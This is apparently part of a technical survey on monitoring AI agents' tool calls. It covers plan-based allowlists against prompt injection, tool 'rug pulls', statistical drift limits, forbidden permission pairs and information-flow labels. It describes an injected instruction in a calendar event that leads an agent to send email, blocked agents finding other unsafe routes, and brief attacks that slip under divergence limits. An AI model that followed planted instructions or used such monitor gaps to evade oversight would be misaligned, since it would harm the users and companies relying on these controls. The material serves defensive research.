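A call can comply with every standing rule and still have nothing to do with the user's request. RATION, described earlier, takes its list of allowed tools from past runs, whereas Shavit derives one from the request. Before the agent reads any tool's output, a language model uses the request and the list of available tools to write a plan. The plan names the tools needed, any argument values the request determines, and any order the calls must follow. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, which takes a median of 5.7 microseconds.

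In one test, the user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact look-ups. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the event's description, and the agent tries to send an email. The monitor blocks the email because the plan doesn't include sending one.

The table shows results for 76 tasks from AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks used to test RATION. An attack counts as successful if the monitor doesn't flag its first harmful step.

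| What the monitor checks | Successful attacks | Normal tasks with a flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| All checks, including order | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Tools and arguments, except for local reads | 4.3% | 25.4% |

With all checks, the rate is 3.3% if the monitor has to catch the first malicious call of any kind, including harmless look-ups. The simple list of tools provides most of the protection, and each further check interrupts more normal work. Exempting tools that only read the user's own data removes some of those interruptions without letting additional harmful steps through. The exemption can't safely cover tools that read web pages, because a request's address can carry data out of the company.

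A second model reviewed the remaining flags without seeing any tool output. On the one set of plans it reviewed, it reduced the share of normal tasks with a flag from 27.6% to 21.1%. It released none of the 226 harmful calls.

These figures come from replaying old records of GPT-4o, so they assume an agent gives up when the monitor blocks a call. The household agents in the review by Dantas and colleagues found other unsafe routes when blocked. A newer model, GPT-5.2, followed the planted instructions in none of 20 live runs without a monitor, so the method had no attacks to stop. A simpler defence, in which a model selects the relevant tools before the agent starts, let 6.5% of attacks succeed in full runs with GPT-4o and didn't reduce the share of normal tasks completed. The case for the more detailed plan is still weak.

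### When a tool changes after approval

A permission applies to a particular tool, but the tool can change after somebody approves it. Security researchers call a malicious change by the tool's provider a "rug pull". *ETDI* (2025) attributes the problem to clients, the programs that connect agents to tool servers, because they typically don't recheck the tool's full definition after approval. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) makes the same criticism of the protocol, which ties the user's approval to the tool's name alone.

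Changes are common, though most are probably harmless. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the protocol's public registry. About 41% had changed details such as a description or destination while their identifiers stayed the same, and 4.2% had moved to a different host. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't show whether those changed too.

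A company can record what it approved, including the hashes described earlier, and compare the tool with that record. Version pinning means using one recorded version instead of the newest. *MCP-38* lists several ways a tool can change, and each requires its own check:

| Change | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| Description or schema | Hash of the full definition |
| Server address | Comparison with the approved host |
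| Code in an installed package | Hash of the package |
| Software the package relies on | Hash of each dependency |
| Code on a remote server | Repeated tests with known answers |

As with slow growth in memory use, the comparison should always use a fixed reference, here the approved version. A server can announce new definitions in the middle of a session, so Zhang's system checks the hash again immediately before each call.

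Asking for approval after every change to a tool can become tiresome. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) looked for a rule that would require approval less often without missing changes that give a tool new powers. In one real update, a tool that runs commands gained an optional argument that let the agent choose which program interprets them. Every old call still worked, so a compatibility check would have found nothing wrong, but a restriction written for one interpreter may not work for another.

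SchemaCaps requests approval if the new schema lets any argument take a value that the old one didn't. Ameur and colleagues compared it with simpler rules on 604 releases of 39 server packages. In these releases, 412 updates expanded what callers could send while keeping old calls valid.

| When the client asks again | Requests for approval | Expansions accepted silently, of 412 |
|---|---:|---:|
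| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| After an expansion (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |
| When old calls might stop working | 617 | 412 |

SchemaCaps avoids some of these requests by ignoring descriptions, but attackers can hide instructions for the model in a description, so a company that doesn't trust the provider should still hash the whole definition. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, development kits and scanners and found none that prompted for new approval after such an expansion, although they couldn't determine how two behaved.

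The hash of a definition stays the same when only the tool's behaviour changes, as with the yen rates described earlier. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated tests with identical inputs on tools from 16 servers. After 77 days, seven tools gave different results, although every server still reported the same version. In a simulated rug pull, a check based on such tests cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. The company could test the currency converter once a week by requesting the yen rate for the same past date. Today's rate would be a poor test because it changes anyway.

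### When a correct monitor enforces the wrong rule

All these monitors depend on someone's interpretation of what the tool should do. Ordinary language often allows several interpretations, and a monitor can enforce the wrong one perfectly, as in VIGIL's calendar error. VIGIL's detection rate of 95.8% doesn't show how often such errors occur when instructions are ambiguous, because Li and colleagues excluded such runs from the labelled set.

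Extra checks on the code can't establish whether the rules interpret the law correctly. Kahani and colleagues wrote their rules in three formal languages and found no disagreement on the hundreds of runs they compared. This shows that the three versions mean the same thing, but all three could rest on a misreading of the law. When the researchers gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 violations independently, its judgments matched their test of success in 99% of data minimisation cases but only 71% of consent cases. Some of the disagreement may be model error. The researchers attribute the disagreement to real uncertainty about when a support message needs consent, and describe their rules as one reasonable reading of the law.

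People also disagree about whether a tool argument gives an agent real power over what the tool does. In SchemaCaps, two of the researchers judged 176 arguments separately and agreed on 84%. Sometimes the instructions contradict themselves. VIGIL found an example in Cloudflare's skills that broke the skills' own rule on handling secrets. No translation can satisfy both the rule and the example, but the alert at least shows the company that it has to choose between them.

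An advantage of a formal rule is that people can test it on past runs before it blocks anything. The instruction "Check the ledger before entering an invoice" is ambiguous when a supplier sends an invoice without a number. If the formal rule requires a search by number, the monitor will block every such invoice, even if the tool has searched by supplier, date and amount. The company could run the rule on last month's records and have its accountants review every entry the monitor would have blocked and a sample of those it would have allowed.

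## Behavioural drift and divergence limits

Suppose the invoice tool's calls to the currency converter rise from 10% of its actions to 30%, while every call is permitted and every run stays within budget. To catch this kind of behavioural drift, a monitor needs a measure of how far the current mix of actions is from the baseline, and a divergence limit, the value of that measure at which it raises an alert. Measuring the difference is easy, but choosing the limit is harder because the mix also varies by chance.

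### Turning behaviour into a distribution

A distribution lists the possible actions and the share of each. In the invoice tool's hypothetical baseline, 60% of actions read a file, 30% call the ledger tool and 10% call the converter. A monitor can describe other aspects of the tool's behaviour in a similar way.

| Feature | What the monitor computes | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool frequency | Share of calls that go to each tool | Converter calls rise from 10% to 30% |
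| Argument variety | Entropy of the arguments | The tool keeps requesting the same exchange rate |
| Time between calls | Share of gaps under 1 second, from 1 to 10 seconds, and longer | Long gaps become common because a service is slow |
| Output type | Share of complete records, records with missing fields, and errors | Records without a date rise from 1% to 6% |

Entropy measures how varied a tool's arguments are. If *p*ᵢ is the share of argument *i*, the entropy in bits is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. A tool that requests four currencies equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If it requests only one, the entropy falls to 0, which may mean the tool is stuck in a loop.

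Times have no natural categories, so the team has to divide them into ranges and keep those ranges fixed. Different ranges give different divergences for the same data, and with a single range the divergence would always be zero.

Call frequencies also don't show the order of calls. A run that checks the ledger before making an entry has the same frequencies as one that checks afterwards. Counting pairs of consecutive calls preserves some of the order, but 20 tools make 400 possible pairs, so the monitor needs far more calls to tell a real change from chance.

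### Measures of difference

Let *p*ᵢ be an action's share in the baseline and *q*ᵢ its share now. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of current behaviour from the baseline is

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

KL(*Q*‖*P*) is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one bit equals 0.693 nats. The order of *P* and *Q* matters because KL(*Q*‖*P*) increases sharply when an action that was rare in the baseline becomes common, while KL(*P*‖*Q*) increases sharply when a common action disappears. If the tool does something that never occurred in the baseline, *p*ᵢ is zero and KL(*Q*‖*P*) becomes infinite.

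The population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in industry, adds the two directions together:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

It has the same problem with zeros. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids it by comparing each distribution with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2:

JS = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*).

Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite and can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit). *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends it when some categories are rare.

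For the change in the invoice tool, the calculation is as follows.

| Action | Baseline | Now | Average | Contribution to JS (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Read a file | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Call the ledger tool | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.000 |
| Call the converter | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.026 |

For the converter, the contribution is ½ [0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.20)] = 0.026. The total is 0.036 nats, or 0.052 bits. The converter accounts for nearly three-quarters of it, so an engineer can check it first. The PSI for the same change is 0.30, so a limit set for one measure can't be used for the other, and a JS limit must also specify nats or bits.

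For several numerical features at once, such as tokens and running time, a monitor can use the Mahalanobis distance,

*D* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

where *x* holds the current values, *μ* the baseline averages, and the matrix *Σ* the baseline variances and covariances. The distance allows for features that normally rise and fall together. Suppose tokens and running time have a correlation of 0.8, because long invoices need more of both. A run that is one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of only 1.1. A run that is one standard deviation above average on tokens and one below on time has a distance of 3.2, although neither value is unusual by itself.

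The behavioural fingerprint that Shavit tested for detecting stolen accounts uses this distance. From each window of 20 calls, the software computes the frequency of each tool, the entropy of each tool's arguments, and four statistics on the time between calls. Three more numbers summarise how well recent calls matched the user's request. An agent with 20 tools has a fingerprint of 47 numbers. Because most of these are computed from only 20 calls, many of them are mostly noise.

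### Why a fixed limit misleads

Take two samples of *n* calls each from a tool whose behaviour hasn't changed. Their shares will still differ a little, so the JS divergence will be above zero. Ba's calibration uses a standard statistic called *G*, which for two samples of equal size is exactly 4*n* times their JS divergence in nats. If both samples come from the same distribution over *k* kinds of action, *G* roughly follows the chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is *k* − 1. The average divergence from chance alone is therefore about

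(*k* − 1) / (4*n*).

With 20 kinds of action and 100 calls in each sample, the average divergence for a tool that hasn't changed is 0.0475, so a limit of 0.05 would be barely above that. The table shows how often such a tool would exceed a limit of 0.05, and which limits would give a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Kinds of action | Normal windows above 0.05, with 100 calls per sample | 5% limit with 100 calls | 5% limit with 1,000 calls |
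|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.042 | 0.0042 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.075 | 0.0075 |

With 1,000 calls per sample, a limit of 0.05 almost never causes a false alarm in any of these cases. But it would miss a real change with a divergence of 0.03, which is four times the limit that gives a 5% false alarm rate for 20 kinds of action.

The same calculation shows how sample size affects the evidence for a change in the invoice tool. With 20 actions in each sample, a divergence of 0.036 gives *G* = 2.9, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large 23% of the time. With 100 actions in each, *G* is 14.5 and the probability is below 0.1%. The monitor needs about 67 actions in each sample to detect a change of this size four times out of five with a 5% false-alarm rate.

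The usual cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI) don't account for sample size. Teams often treat a value below 0.10 as little change and a value of 0.25 or more as a reason to act. With ten categories and 100 observations in each sample, about 83% of comparisons would exceed 0.10 without any real change, and about 19% would exceed 0.25. With 1,000 observations in each sample, a threshold of only 0.034 would give a 5% false-alarm rate.

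The right limit also depends on the size of the baseline relative to the current window. If the baseline has *n* calls and the window has *m*, the multiplier for JS divergence is 8*nm* / (*n* + *m*). This equals 4*n* when the samples are equal and approaches 8*m* when the baseline is much larger than the window. Ba lists only 8*m* for JS divergence, which doubles the statistic if the samples are equal. In Ba's simulations with five categories, the equivalent mistake with PSI raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

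A statistically significant change may still be unimportant. In one of Ba's examples, a bank's chatbot handles 5,000 messages in each of two weeks, and the share about account balances rises from 25% to 33%. The PSI is 0.036, nearly ten times the 5% limit of 0.0038, so chance is a very poor explanation. But 0.036 is also well inside the "little change" band, and Ba classes the change as small and not an emergency. As with the slope test for memory use, a team should also decide how large a change has to be before somebody investigates it.

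The chi-squared approximation needs enough calls of each kind, and a common rule is an expected count of at least five in every category. With 100 calls over 20 kinds of action, that holds only if all the kinds are equally common. A real tool will use some actions rarely, so the 40% in the table is a rough figure. In Ba's simulations with five categories, the actual false-alarm rate was 5.8% with 100 observations per sample and 5.1% with 500, against a target of 5%.

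Ba's results on detecting real drift are less reliable. For a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, with five categories and 1,000 observations in each sample, Ba reports that the *G* test detects the change 28% of the time, but Ba's own formula gives about 70%. A team that needs to know its detection rate should simulate it with its own records.

### Calls that aren't independent

Ba's calibration assumes that calls are independent, but calls within a task influence one another. A foreign invoice leads to several converter calls in a row, while a domestic invoice leads to none. A thousand calls from 100 tasks therefore contain less information than a thousand unrelated calls.

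Survey statisticians handle a similar problem by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With ten calls per task and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 1,000 calls carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. Without this correction, a monitor that tracks 20 kinds of action would exceed its limit in about 93% of normal windows instead of the intended 5%.

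A safer way to set the limit is to resample whole tasks:

1. From records of normal work, draw at random as many tasks as the baseline contains, and separately as many as a typical window contains.
2. Compute the JS divergence between the two groups.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Set the limit at the 95th percentile of the results.

This method, a form of the bootstrap, keeps each task's calls together and doesn't rely on the chi-squared approximation. It still needs normal records that include ordinary variation, such as the month-end rush of invoices.

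The sample sizes in the first step have to match those in the live comparison. Splitting the baseline in half and measuring how far apart the halves are can set the limit too low, because a small live window varies more. Suppose the baseline has 1,000 actions of 20 kinds, the live window has 100, and the actions are independent. Comparing the halves, which contain 500 actions each, gives a 5% limit of 0.015, but the correct limit for comparing 1,000 actions with 100 is 0.041. With the lower limit, more than 90% of normal windows would raise an alert.

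*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) reports an error of this size in a simulation of 17 agents at a financial institution. The monitor converts each agent's written reasoning into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and measures how far their direction has moved from a baseline. Limits based on half-splits flagged about 90% of the normal agents in the highest-risk group. When the bootstrap matched the live test, the monitor flagged every agent with simulated drift and no normal agents.

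The separation may be this clean only because the simulated drift was large. The study also measured written reasoning, so its limits don't apply to tool calls, but the need to match sample sizes still holds because it follows from the arithmetic.

### A published limit of 0.877

A limit can also fail when someone confuses one quantity with another. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software for running teams of agents built with different frameworks. Its abstract lists drift bounds with a "Jensen-Shannon divergence threshold" Θ of 0.877. If the unit is nats, the monitor can never raise an alert, because this divergence can't exceed 0.693 nats.

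In bits, the limit of 0.877 can be reached but is extremely loose. If the invoice tool stopped using its files and the ledger and only called the converter, its divergence from baseline would be 0.76 bits. It would reach the limit if it replaced about 96% of its actions with ones it had never taken before and kept the old proportions among the rest.

The 0.877 figure may not be a divergence. In the same paper, Bhardwaj also calls Θ the "reliability index" of AgentAssert, an earlier system whose drift formulas Qualixar OS reuses. A reliability index normally rises as behaviour improves, while divergence rises as behaviour moves away from the baseline, so 0.877 could be a sensible reliability score but a nearly useless divergence limit. Because the two descriptions conflict, a team shouldn't copy the number into a drift monitor.

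Some monitors do turn the scale around. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) propose a score for groups of agents at banks,

*M*₂ = 1 − JS / ln 2,

which is 1 when observed behaviour matches expectations and 0 when the two have nothing in common. On this scale, 0.877 corresponds to a divergence of 0.123 bits, or 0.085 nats, and an alert has to trigger when the score falls below the limit. A record of any limit should therefore include the formula, the unit and the direction.

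### How early a divergence gives warning

Several studies have tested whether a change in an agent's mix of actions can be detected before the agent breaks a rule. The main experiment in *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulates an agent with six tools, two each of low, moderate and high risk. At first, 75% of its calls go to the low-risk tools. From step 50, that share falls gradually to 15%, while the moderate-risk share rises from 20% to 75%. The agent never uses a forbidden tool, so the rule checker never raises an alert.

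Fernandez's monitor compares the agent with a fixed baseline recorded over the first 50 steps. Its score is weighted 40% on JS divergence, 35% on the average risk of the tools the agent uses, and 25% on how deeply the agent delegates work to other agents. The monitor raises an alert when the smoothed score reaches 0.20. The table gives the detection delay, counted from step 50.

| Simulated change | Delay in a 300-step run | Delay in a 1,000-step run |
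|---|---:|---:|
| More moderate-risk tools | 206 steps | 744 steps |
| Deeper delegation | 80 steps | 286 steps |
| More moderate-risk and high-risk tools | 208 steps | 752 steps |

The final scores were nearly the same in the short and long runs, which suggests that the long runs made the same change more slowly. Slow drift therefore had much more time to do harm before the alert. In a separate test with a common agent framework, the delay averaged 126 steps over six runs, but a simple program with preset probabilities, rather than a language model, chose the tools.

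Another detector in the study used a rolling baseline. When the agent moved to moderate-risk tools, this detector's score peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the baseline adjusted to the change. This is the same weakness described earlier for slow growth in memory use. The final score was still higher than the fixed-baseline score of 0.217, but the two scores use different formulas and aren't directly comparable.

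The results don't show that 0.20 is a good threshold, and Fernandez reports no false-alarm rate. One segment of the main experiment already scored 0.154 before the drift began, and the score was only 0.217 afterwards. More than half of the 0.154 came from the average risk of the tools, which the monitor doesn't compare with the baseline. An agent that had always used tools with an average risk of 0.6 would score at least 0.21 and cause a permanent alert without drifting.

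Fernandez also proves that no function of a rule checker's yes-or-no answer can detect this kind of drift, because two runs that pass get the same answer even if their mixes of actions differ. The proof assumes that each rule applies to a single action at a time, which Fernandez considers true of every practical enforcement system. But RATION's running totals and VIGIL's rules on order, described earlier, depend on several actions at once. Such rules could catch some forms of drift, but only those that someone had thought to forbid.

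De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander's AI laboratory simulated drift in two stages and found that their score raised an alert earlier than a monitor that waits for a prohibited outcome. They designed the drift to demonstrate this and make no claim about the method's performance in production. An early warning is possible only when the mix of actions changes before the harm begins. For example, if the converter's provider starts quoting yen per 100 units, the totals are wrong immediately, but the invoice tool may keep making the same calls.

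Brief attacks are also hard to detect with a divergence limit. Suppose one call in a window of 1,000 goes to a tool that never appeared in the baseline. That call adds about 0.00035 nats to the JS divergence, while the 5% limit for 20 kinds of action is 0.0075. A rule that flags first contact with an outside service would catch the call at once.

Shavit's results support this. The tests used 12 invented users, each with a different mix of tasks, and sessions of about 51 calls assembled from records of simulated office work. In some sessions, an attack replaced one or two tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, behavioural detectors found 7% to 12% of these hijacks, hardly better than the 5% that random flagging would find. The extra scores for how well each call matched the request didn't help the fingerprint detect stolen accounts or gradual drift either. Drift monitoring is better suited to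 changes that last for many tasks.

### Telling harmful change from harmless change

A divergence measures how much behaviour has changed but not whether the change is a problem. The 30% of actions that now go to the converter could have at least two explanations. The company may have taken on more foreign suppliers, or the tool may have started converting domestic invoices that are already in the right currency. The invented figures below give the same overall change in both cases.

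| | Baseline | More foreign suppliers | Fault in the tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of all actions that concern foreign invoices | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Converter calls, as a share of actions on foreign invoices | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Converter calls, as a share of actions on domestic invoices | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Converter calls, as a share of all actions | 10% | 30% | 30% |

If the ledger share stays at 30% throughout, the overall JS divergence is 0.036 nats in both cases. Comparing each type of invoice with its own baseline distinguishes them. Neither type diverges when there are more foreign suppliers, but domestic invoices diverge by 0.10 nats when the tool has the fault. The monitor should take the invoice type from the company's supplier records, because a faulty tool might label a domestic invoice as foreign.

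A model update needs a different comparison because it can affect every type of work at once. The company can run the old and new models on the same invoices, with the ledger tool switched off. If the mix of actions differs on identical inputs, new suppliers can't be the cause. The only difference may be that the new model reads each file once where the old one read it twice. The company can then use the accountants' 50 test invoices with known answers to check whether the results are still correct, although 50 correct answers out of 50 are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

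The company can make this comparison only if it knows when the model changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that an outside provider can update a model when the customer has changed nothing. Their system checks the provider's interface for new versions and records the model version and a hash of the agent's instructions. If behaviour on fixed inputs changes while every recorded version stays the same, the company should suspect an unannounced update or a change in an outside service. Drift that begins on the day of a release is probably related to the release, but it may still be harmful.

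JS divergence gives equal weight to an extra ledger look-up and an extra ledger entry if their shares change by the same amount, but a wrong entry does more damage. The company should therefore investigate a shift towards writing data or contacting outside services sooner than a shift towards reading. Fernandez builds this difference into the score by giving each tool a risk value from 0 to 1, but someone has to choose those values, and a poor choice could hide a dangerous change.

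The best evidence of harm comes from the results of the tool's work. The accountants can check a random sample of ledger entries from before and after the change and compare the error rates, or count how often suppliers dispute a payment. This evidence may take weeks to arrive, so in the meantime the company can keep the old baseline and require approval for the actions whose share has grown most.

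A harmless change, such as taking on new foreign suppliers, can still have harmful effects. The suppliers' invoices may put the day before the month, and the tool may read 4 March as 3 April. It would follow the same steps as before on each foreign invoice, so a comparison by type would show no drift. The agent-written tools that returned wrong answers in EvolveTool-Bench show the same danger, since a tool that was wrong from the start can keep a stable mix of actions.

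## Faults that appear only when tools are combined

Two tools can cause harm together even when each stays within its budget and permissions and keeps a steady mix of actions. *Beyond Component Testing* traces many agent failures to interactions among the planner, memory, tools and users. Conventional tests cover the components and a limited set of interactions, so they can miss these faults.

Some composition faults come from incompatible assumptions. Suppose an invoice tool returns an amount of 1,250 in euros to a ledger tool that expects cents. The ledger then shows €12.50, even though both tools pass their own tests and both schemas correctly describe the amount as a number.

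Other faults occur when tools share a resource. Suppose the exchange-rate service allows the company 1,000 requests a day, and the invoice tool and a reporting tool each have a limit of 600. On a busy day each makes 550 requests. Neither exceeds its limit, but the service refuses the last 100 requests. The refused requests may come from a tool whose use has not grown.

Permitted steps can also combine into a forbidden action. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a private file and to send messages, but not to send the file's contents outside the company. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a database tool and a project-management tool that are each acceptable alone. Its monitor blocks their use in sequence because database records would flow to an outside service.

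| Fault | Useful signals |
|---|---|
| Incompatible assumptions | Two tools disagree about the same item, or work together for the first time |
| Shared resources | Total use, summed over every tool that draws on the resource |
| Permitted steps with a forbidden result | A task uses a forbidden pair of permissions, or private data reaches an outside destination |

To catch the euro error, the monitor can compare each ledger entry with the amount on the invoice. If they differ by a factor of exactly 100, the cause is probably the units. For the exchange-rate service, the monitor can keep a running total of requests from both tools, like the totals described earlier for a single task. This total should include requests that time out.

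### Too many combinations to test

An agent with 30 tools can make 900 different sequences of two calls and 27,000 sequences of three, if it can call the same tool more than once. At one minute per test, the pairs would take 15 hours and the three-call sequences almost 19 days. The 810,000 sequences of four calls would take about a year and a half. Testing each sequence once could also miss faults that depend on what the calls contain. A single test of the invoice and ledger tools could expose the euro error, but a leak of bank details may happen only with certain invoices.

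A monitor can watch for new tool sequences, so nobody has to test every sequence in advance. It records which tool follows which during normal work and raises an alert when an unfamiliar pair appears. For example, somebody should check the units the first time a newly written tool passes an amount to the ledger.

Longer sequences produce many more alerts because they have more possible kinds, so a larger share of them will usually be rare. The Good–Turing estimate, used earlier for first-time permissions, can also estimate the share of future sequences that will be new. In an invented example, a log contains 4,000 pairs of consecutive calls, and 20 kinds of pair occur exactly once. About 0.5% of future pairs will then be new, or 25 in a month with 5,000 pairs. If a log of 4,000 three-call sequences has 200 kinds that occur exactly once, about 5% of future sequences will be new, or 250 in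 a month with 5,000 sequences.

Checking only consecutive pairs of tool calls also misses combinations with a harmless call in between. The monitor can instead pair each tool with every tool used earlier in the same task, but this produces more pairs, many of them between tools that exchanged no data.

Monitoring for new sequences of tool calls can't detect the leak of bank details through the currency converter, because the invoice tool calls the converter for every foreign invoice. Only the content of the request would be different.

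### Forbidden pairs of permissions

A monitor can apply a rule against a particular pair of permissions without any history. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, to see how often such pairs occur. It sorted the skills by eight capabilities, such as reading files and contacting the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations. Individually, 651 of the skills contained none of these combinations, but 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills contained at least one.

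Wang and colleagues estimate that only 18% of the flagged cases are real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 27%. Two language models and then a human reviewer judged 200 of the cases, 20 for each combination of capabilities, and the estimate weights the results by how common each combination is. Reading files together with outgoing network access accounted for 72% of the flagged pairs, but only 2 of its 20 sampled cases were valid. Some of the errors arose because the software assigned capabilities by searching for patterns in code and descriptions. Its labels for file reading agreed with a language model's barely more often than expected by chance.

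A company can enforce a ban on a pair of permissions by removing one of them before a task starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. One rule removes web access if the agent can also read uploaded files. Two others prevent an agent from having database access together with web access or external email, except in departments whose work requires the combination.

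Normally, a classifier first limits the agent's permissions to those the task seems to need. Noyan also examined what would happen if an attacker bypassed the classifier, so that the rules applied to every permission a department's agents may hold.

| Department | Reduction in permissions, weighted by risk | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31%) |
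| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The other three | 0% | 0 of 270 |

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions. All 28 in Data and Analytics needed web access but no uploaded file. They lost web access only because every department has permission to read uploads. With the classifier in place, no forbidden pair was left, so the rules never removed a permission. But the classifier withheld a necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks.

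Noyan proposes blocking at the second use instead. The agent would keep both permissions, and the monitor would stop it only if it used one and then tried to use the other. In principle this would spare the 56 tasks, but the study did not evaluate it, because that would require a working agent rather than task descriptions. Agents sometimes use permissions that a task doesn't strictly need, so the number of interruptions could be higher.

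Even this rule would be too crude for the invoice tool. For every foreign invoice, the tool reads a private file and the converter then contacts an outside service. A rule against that pair of actions would block every foreign invoice, although the request to the service normally contains only a currency and a date.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control avoids this problem by tracking the data. The monitor attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to anything derived from it, and checks the label before the data leaves. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use labels that list who may read the data. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, then

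readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

so only people who may read both *x* and *y* may read *z*. The monitor allows a message only if every recipient is on the list for its contents.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that can label a tool's result as a whole or label each field separately. The choice makes a large difference for the invoice tool.

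| Step | One label for the whole invoice | Separate labels for fields |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Only accountants may read any of it | Only accountants may read the bank details, but the rate provider may also read the currency and date |
| Send the currency and date to the provider | Blocked | Allowed |
| Send a request that also contains the bank details | Blocked | Blocked |
| Enter the amount in the ledger | Allowed | Allowed |

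Separate labels are hard to justify when a language model extracts the fields, because the model reads the whole invoice at once. The currency code in the model's answer may depend on the bank details, so the cautious choice is to give the code the strictest label in the invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding which parts of a model's input to label separately among the open challenges.

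The company could make an exception for currency codes from a fixed list. Deliberately relaxing a label like this is called declassification. It carries some risk, because a choice among 150 codes can convey about 7 bits per request, but a free-text field could convey far more.

Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. A supplier wrote the invoice, so its text is untrusted, as is any decision the model makes after reading it. If the company requires a trusted decision for every ledger entry, the monitor will block all the entries.

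### How labels spread

Combining labels can only add restrictions, so a program's label can become so strict that the program can no longer do anything useful. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) calls this "label creep".

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an agent makes *n* calls and remembers everything it reads, and *k* of the calls, at random positions, return private data. From the first of these onwards, every call carries the private label. The expected share of calls with that label is

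*k*(*n* + 1) / ((*k* + 1)*n*).

In a task with 20 calls, the share is 53% if one call returns private data, 84% if four do, and 95% if ten do.

Dividing the work among several agents helps because each has its own memory. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using randomly generated tasks and no language model. Labels spread less when more agents shared the work, when agents communicated directly, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. In tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, sending all messages through a central agent raised the share of restricted calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links.

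More agents also mean more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. None of the arrangements stopped the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that some declassification is necessary. They counted calls with a restrictive label, but a real policy might still allow many of those calls, so the count doesn't show how many tasks would fail.

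Label creep also depends on the tracking method. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) compared a method that follows values as a program copies them with a stricter one that also considers whether private data affects which lines of code run. The simpler method produced 45% less label creep, but it misses private information that can be inferred from which lines run.

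With language models, another option is to estimate which inputs influenced an answer and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) reports that its method removed significantly more label creep than six of seven alternatives, and that no attack got past a policy requiring trusted data. The method kept the labels of almost all the inputs involved in attacks, but the estimate can be wrong, and a missing label can let private data leak.

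### The cost in completed tasks

Strict labels can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier systems of this kind reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by up to 30%. They consider the comparison unfair because the agents without labels could act freely, while many real products ask a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore counted how often each type of agent would need approval. The results below are for o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

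| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Uses labels and asks only when a check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, built on FIDES | 59.1% | about 17 |

FIDES stores untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them, so the model's label stays unrestricted for longer. Prudentia also gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so the model can choose a route that needs fewer approvals. For example, if an email contains ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of asking for approval of each job. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2% against 75.7%).

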